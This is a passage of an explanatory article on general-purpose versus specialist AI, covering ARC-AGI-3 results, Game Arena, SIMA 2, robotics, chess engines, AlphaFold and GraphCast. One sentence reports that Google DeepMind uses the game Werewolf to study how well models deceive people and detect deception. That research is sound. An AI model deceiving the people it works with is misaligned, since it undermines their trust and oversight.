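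According to Hassabis, AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply matrices, an operation that takes up much of the computation in neural networks, and Google was testing AlphaEvolve on problems from data centres to quantum computing. He compares its search through possible programs to AlphaGo's search for the best move. The two systems also share their main restriction, since both need a score that a computer can calculate.

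### Chat and reasoning in one product

At first, OpenAI sold its reasoning models separately from its chat models, so users had to choose between them. In OpenAI's own tests, people strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. Reasoning also made answers slower and more expensive, which was wasteful for simple questions.

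GPT-5, released in August 2025, put OpenAI's fast models and slower reasoning models under one name. A program called a router analyzed each request and chose which kind of model would handle it. Users saw one general system, but it wasn't strictly a generalist because it still contained separate models. OpenAI planned to combine them into one model later.

DeepSeek had already shown that a single model could do both, at some cost. R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed English and Chinese and was poor at following instructions. DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, ordinary writing tasks and training on preferences to produce R1. These are some of the scores before and after:

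| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 78.8% |

R1 became far more useful as an assistant and kept most of its reasoning ability, but it lost nearly ten points on the hardest mathematics test in the table. That result would suit a company with millions of users better than a team that only wanted to win olympiads.

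### Google's change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind and become its chair, as well as Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over. Pichai, quoted in *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), said Kavukcuoglu would be responsible for all model development, the lab's research, and the teams behind the Gemini app, which had more than 950 million monthly users.

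Kavukcuoglu's career covers the whole shift from game-playing systems to general-purpose models. He started DeepMind's deep learning team and helped develop DQN in 2013. As head of the lab, his job now combines research and the Gemini products. He reports directly to Pichai, the head of Google, but does not have Hassabis's old title of chief executive.

Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, gives two explanations. One, from Google and Hassabis, is that he chose to go. He had been handing over Gemini and other daily work for about a year, and had never much liked being a technology executive. Hassabis told staff that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. He still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

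The other explanation is that Hassabis lost a struggle for control. After Google's image generator failed embarrassingly in 2024, he demanded more power over the company's AI and got it. But Kavukcuoglu later moved to California, oversight of Gemini went with him, and Google began to concentrate its AI leadership there instead of in London.

The circumstances give some support to the second account. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, had missed its June launch date. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer and co-led Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic. On the day of the announcement, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also said he was leaving to start a company that will automate research. Oriol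 Vinyals, who had led AlphaStar, went with him.

A late model and a run of departures would give Google a reason to want new management, but they don't show that it forced Hassabis out. The year-long handover fits a gradual decision to step back at least as well as a sudden removal. Both explanations could be partly true if he gave up a job that had become less attractive. Either way, he kept the long-term science and gave up Gemini, which had become the lab's main business.

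## 2025–2026: Games and robots return, and where specialists remain

DeepMind and OpenAI trained their early agents on games. By 2025, researchers were mostly using games to test general models, which usually have to play without practising first. General models also began to control robots, a field OpenAI had left in 2020. But dedicated systems still play much better chess, and scientists still use them to predict protein shapes and the weather.

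### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced 135 small video games, 110 of which were kept private so that AI developers couldn't train on them. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Random play almost never succeeds after the easy opening level, so an agent like DQN, which had to stumble on a reward before it could learn anything, would have little chance.

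The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among the testers who finished the level. If that figure is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. An AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%.

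The foundation's statement that humans can solve every game means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. Even so, the best general model scored only 0.5% in March 2026. These scores come mainly from ARC Prize's *Results* page, and the May figure from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*:

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
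| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The two highest scores came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup keeps only the notes a model writes between moves, while the adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one.

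The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. The adapted one is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. The improvement since March is very large under both setups.

Astra's notes show that it wrote down each game's rules and the positions of objects in a compact code of its own, then used them to plan. MuZero also learned a model of each game and planned with it, but it needed at least millions of frames of practice. In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions to learn than AI, even after AI could finish the games.

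Despite its efficiency, Astra cost far more per game than a human tester. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Nobody outside the labs knows how much the models practised on similar games. The foundation had warned that a developer could generate huge numbers of lookalikes for training, and it suspected that something like this had happened with its earlier puzzles. While solving one of those puzzles, Gemini 3 used their standard numbering of colours without having been told it. Labs also have a reason to aim for a high score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists the ARC-AGI-3 result among the model's main achievements.

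The private games have different mechanics from the public ones, so memorising particular games can't explain the result. ARC Prize considers the result real progress towards general ability. But because all the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, it does not call Astra AGI.

### Game Arena: strength in one game doesn't carry over

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena, where general models play against each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gives the reasons. Games have clear results, and opponents get harder as models improve, so the test shouldn't become too easy. The post also acknowledged that Stockfish and AlphaZero "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". Hassabis was just as frank about how well language models played, writing "not very well atm!" in a message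 reproduced in Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*

Chess was the first game. The model receives a text description of the position and the moves so far, and must reply with a move. It doesn't get a list of legal moves, and it loses the game if it makes four invalid attempts in a row. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced the addition of poker, in which players bet without seeing each other's cards, and Werewolf, in which a group tries to work out through conversation which members are secretly working against it. Google DeepMind also wanted to use Werewolf to study how well models deceive people and detect deception, without the risks of studying this in real use.

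*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models from February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf, but in poker it lost an average of 15 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands. GPT-5.2 beat every opponent in poker, winning an average of 47 big blinds per hundred hands, but its chess rating was almost 400 points below Gemini 3 Pro's.

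Luck doesn't explain the poker result, because each model played about 180,000 hands and each pair of models played every shuffled deck twice, swapping seats the second time. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have been too cautious. When it had posted the big blind and its opponent raised, it folded 44% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2.

These models are generalists in a way that AlphaZero's networks were not, because the same weights can play all three games. But a high rank in one game was a poor predictor of rank in the others, so results from a single game are still weak evidence of general ability.

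### SIMA 2: Gemini in 3D worlds

SIMA 2 revives the aim of OpenAI's Universe, a single agent that can use many programs through the screen, keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini. Unlike Universe's agents, it understood language and pictures before it played any games. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one.

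Understanding a game wasn't enough to play it, though. Without extra training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks in the team's automatically scored tests, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. The team therefore trained SIMA 2 in three stages:

1. It learned to imitate recordings of people playing, labelled with instructions such as "craft a stone axe". The team mixed in some of Gemini's original training data so that it wouldn't forget its other skills.
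2. It learned from a smaller set of examples to which Gemini Pro had added reasoning and conversation, so that it could think and talk while acting.
3. It practised tasks with reinforcement learning, earning a reward when software could confirm that it had succeeded.

SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, an earlier agent not built on Gemini, and came close to human performance on many tasks, though not in combat. In *Minecraft*, which was not among its training games, SIMA 2 succeeded at least once at 26 of 50 types of task, compared with two for SIMA 1.

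This training made the model worse at other things. Its score fell by 8% on a programming test, 15% on the AIME mathematics exam and 20% on graduate-level science questions, relative to the original Gemini. Losing a fifth of its science score is a lot for a general model, though the SIMA Team calls the losses minor. Learning many tasks similarly made Gato worse at Atari.

SIMA 2 also made progress on a harder problem, which is that most tasks have no score. In *ASKA*, a Viking survival game SIMA 2 had never seen, a separate Gemini model scored video of each attempt from 0 to 100. After training on the scored attempts, SIMA 2 improved to an average above 50, the threshold for success, on every task in a fixed set. Gemini could also invent new tasks for it. This could let an agent practise where nobody has written a reward, but the agent will learn the wrong thing wherever the grader is mistaken.

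How a game is presented to a model greatly affects how hard it is to play. Downing (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, describes GPT-6 Astra clearing the orc starting area in 40 minutes without dying. The model read data from the game's server instead of looking at the screen, so it avoided much of the visual work SIMA 2 had to do.

### General models in robots

Google DeepMind takes a similar approach to robots, training Gemini further on actions. It introduced the first of these models, Gemini Robotics, in 2025. The SIMA Team explains that what such a model has learned from the internet helps a robot handle objects and scenes that were not in its robot training. But these models still learn their actions mostly by imitating demonstrations that someone has to record.

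OpenAI has also returned to robotics. By September 2025 it was hiring researchers to work on humanoid robots, according to Wired. Wojciech Zaremba had attributed the 2020 closure of its robotics team mainly to a shortage of data, and pretraining now makes up for some of that shortage. A model that already recognises a cup and understands "put it on the shelf" needs robot data mostly to learn how to move.

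Practice in virtual worlds may supply some of that. SIMA 2 trained only in games and research simulations, but it could find its way around photorealistic scenes made by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds from a description or a picture. The SIMA Team hopes that these skills will eventually carry over to robots. The evidence is still slight, because the team described examples from these scenes without measuring a success rate. SIMA 2 also acts by pressing keys and moving a mouse, so it doesn't have to deal with the friction and delays of real hardware.

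### Why chess engines still win

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, provide the most recent measured comparison between general models and a dedicated chess network. They estimated each model's rating from 32 games against engines of different strengths. They also built a model called Queen, which combines a small language model with a network from Leela Chess Zero, the open-source successor to AlphaZero. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the paper's rating for the Leela network itself:

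| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network, without search | 2,987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Queen | 2,697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |

These ratings imply that the Leela network would score about 99% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The full engine, which also searches ahead, would be stronger still. The test predates Gemini 4 and didn't include GPT-6, so the gap may have narrowed.

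In ordinary chess positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided mistakes 89% of the time, compared with 97% for Queen. But if each choice were independent, Gemini would get through 40 moves without a mistake about 1% of the time, and Queen about 31%.

The Leela network also needs far less computation. It has 240 million parameters and processes the board's 64 squares at once. By the usual estimate of 2 calculations per parameter for each square, evaluating a position takes about 31 billion calculations. GPT-3 needed more than ten times as many to write a single token, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before choosing a move. With the same computing power, the specialist can evaluate many more positions.

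General models are better at explaining chess. Queen's language model draws information from the Leela network through attention, much as words in a transformer draw on one another. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained it to answer simple questions, such as which pieces stand on a given line of the board. They then had it explain the positions after its three most promising moves, combined those explanations into a better one for the original position, and trained it on the result. This loop resembles AlphaGo Zero's, but uses written explanations instead of move probabilities. Seven rounds raised Queen's rating from 1,782 to 2,697.

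Queen's explanations of chess ideas were still less accurate than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations and may have scored its own style higher, but it also rated Gemini's as more accurate than Queen's.

When the researchers removed the Leela network from an early version of Queen, its rating fell from 1,782 to 514, though 514 is only a rough figure for a player that lost every game. Nearly all of that version's strength clearly came from the specialist network inside it. Novaknown's headline stresses the 514, but comparing it with Queen's 2,697 isn't fair because the test used the early version.

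Engine developers are also still improving the specialists. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) gave Leela Chess Zero a new transformer network designed for chess. The new network was more than 100 rating points stronger than the older one without being larger, and it helped Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a computer chess cup. Chess players get very strong play from these programs at almost no cost, so they have little reason to wait for a general model to catch up.

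### Proteins and weather

Outside games, AlphaFold is the clearest example of a specialist system that general models haven't replaced. It predicts the three-dimensional positions of a protein's atoms from the sequence of amino acids that make up the protein. AlphaFold 2, the breakthrough version from 2020, learned from structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over decades. It also compares related proteins from different species, because two parts of the sequence that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein.

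People rarely describe the positions of a protein's atoms in sentences, so a language model may not learn them even from everything written about the protein. The data AlphaFold needs is in scientific databases, in a form that suits a network designed for it. Google DeepMind also had to compute each structure only once. It has published predictions for about 200 million proteins, and Hassabis says more than 3 million researchers use the database. Looking up a prediction takes much less computation than having a large model reason about the protein again.

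Weather forecasting also suits a specialist. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) described Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from 39 years of weather records. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. Each prediction becomes input for the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

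GraphCast produced a weather forecast in under a minute on one TPU and was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures. It had about 37 million parameters, fewer than a third as many as GPT-1. A forecaster needs precise numbers for more than a million points around the world, several times a day. A language model would have to generate those numbers token by token, and training on history or law wouldn't make them more accurate.

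In chess, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, the task stays the same and people need it done a huge number of times. Developers have plenty of suitable data and can measure accuracy precisely, by the result of a game, a laboratory measurement or the next day's weather. Training a specialist is worthwhile under those conditions, but it makes no sense for an ARC-AGI-3 game that nobody has seen before and that a player may meet only once.

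### Hassabis's case for general models that use specialists

In his March 2026 essay for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Hassabis wrote that DeepMind's scientific models were impressive but "highly specialized". He argued that creating limitless clean energy or curing diseases that nobody understands would require a general system that can find connections between subjects and suggest new hypotheses.

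He wants the general system to use specialist systems as tools. To find a protein's shape, for example, it could run AlphaFold. He expects AGI to combine Gemini's understanding of the world, AlphaGo's methods of search and planning, and these specialist tools.

This division of work is sensible because calling AlphaFold leaves the general model's weights unchanged, whereas SIMA 2 lost some of its ability in science when it learned to play games. Scientists could also improve AlphaFold without retraining the general model. Putting a specialist's knowledge into words also loses some of its skill, since Queen is rated 290 points below the Leela network inside it.

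A general model with tools can still use them at the wrong time or rely too much on their results. If AlphaFold gets a structure wrong, the model may base a whole hypothesis on the error. Some problems also have no ready-made tool, though GPT-6 Astra could sometimes write its own. In a separate ARC-AGI-3 test that let it run code, it wrote small programs for particular games, including one to solve a maze and another to predict where guards would move. It could do that because the rules were simple enough to work out by playing. AlphaFold, by contrast, depended on laboratory measurements that programming could not have replaced.

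There is less evidence that a general system can make the connections Hassabis describes. His main example is an "AI co-scientist" that analysed decades of research and reached the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that a team at Imperial College London had already spent years developing and testing. The match is a good sign, but people can more easily recognise an answer they already know is right than pick out a correct new one from many suggestions.

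### Silver and Sutton's objection

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks the labs have relied too much on human writing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton argued that developers are running out of high-quality human data. They also argued that a system trained to imitate people can become broadly competent but can't discover what people don't yet know.

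Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously from their own actions over months or years, instead of treating each conversation separately. The reward would come from measurable effects in the world rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. If a user asked for help getting fitter, the agent could learn from changes in heart rate, sleep and steps. A person who rates the advice before anyone has followed it may reject a good plan because it looks strange, as AlphaGo's 37th move did.

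Developments since then support part of this argument. The biggest gains in mathematics and programming came after the labs added large amounts of reinforcement learning, and general models have now helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Such models can therefore go beyond what people have written, even though they all started with human text. Starting there hasn't limited them as a strict reading of the argument would suggest. Similarly, AlphaGo Master started from human games and still far surpassed human players.

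Developers of general models reply that human data is the best place to start learning from experience. The SIMA Team cites Silver and Sutton in support of learning by acting, but points out that earlier agents trained from scratch mostly failed outside the settings they had trained in. In the team's *ASKA* experiment, Gemini's pretraining gave the agent enough ability to attempt the tasks, and Gemini could also choose tasks and score the results. An untrained network might never earn a reward in the same game.

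That reply is more convincing about how an agent can start learning than about how far it can improve. Gemini, which scores SIMA 2's attempts, learned its judgment from people, so it could give a low score to a better strategy that is unfamiliar. This matters little for tasks like gathering berries, but it would matter much more in science, where an agent would need rewards from real experiments, which are slow and expensive.

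Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that is trying to build more capable AI mainly through reinforcement learning. If it uses no human data, it will need another source of the varied tasks and rewards that Google DeepMind can get from Gemini.
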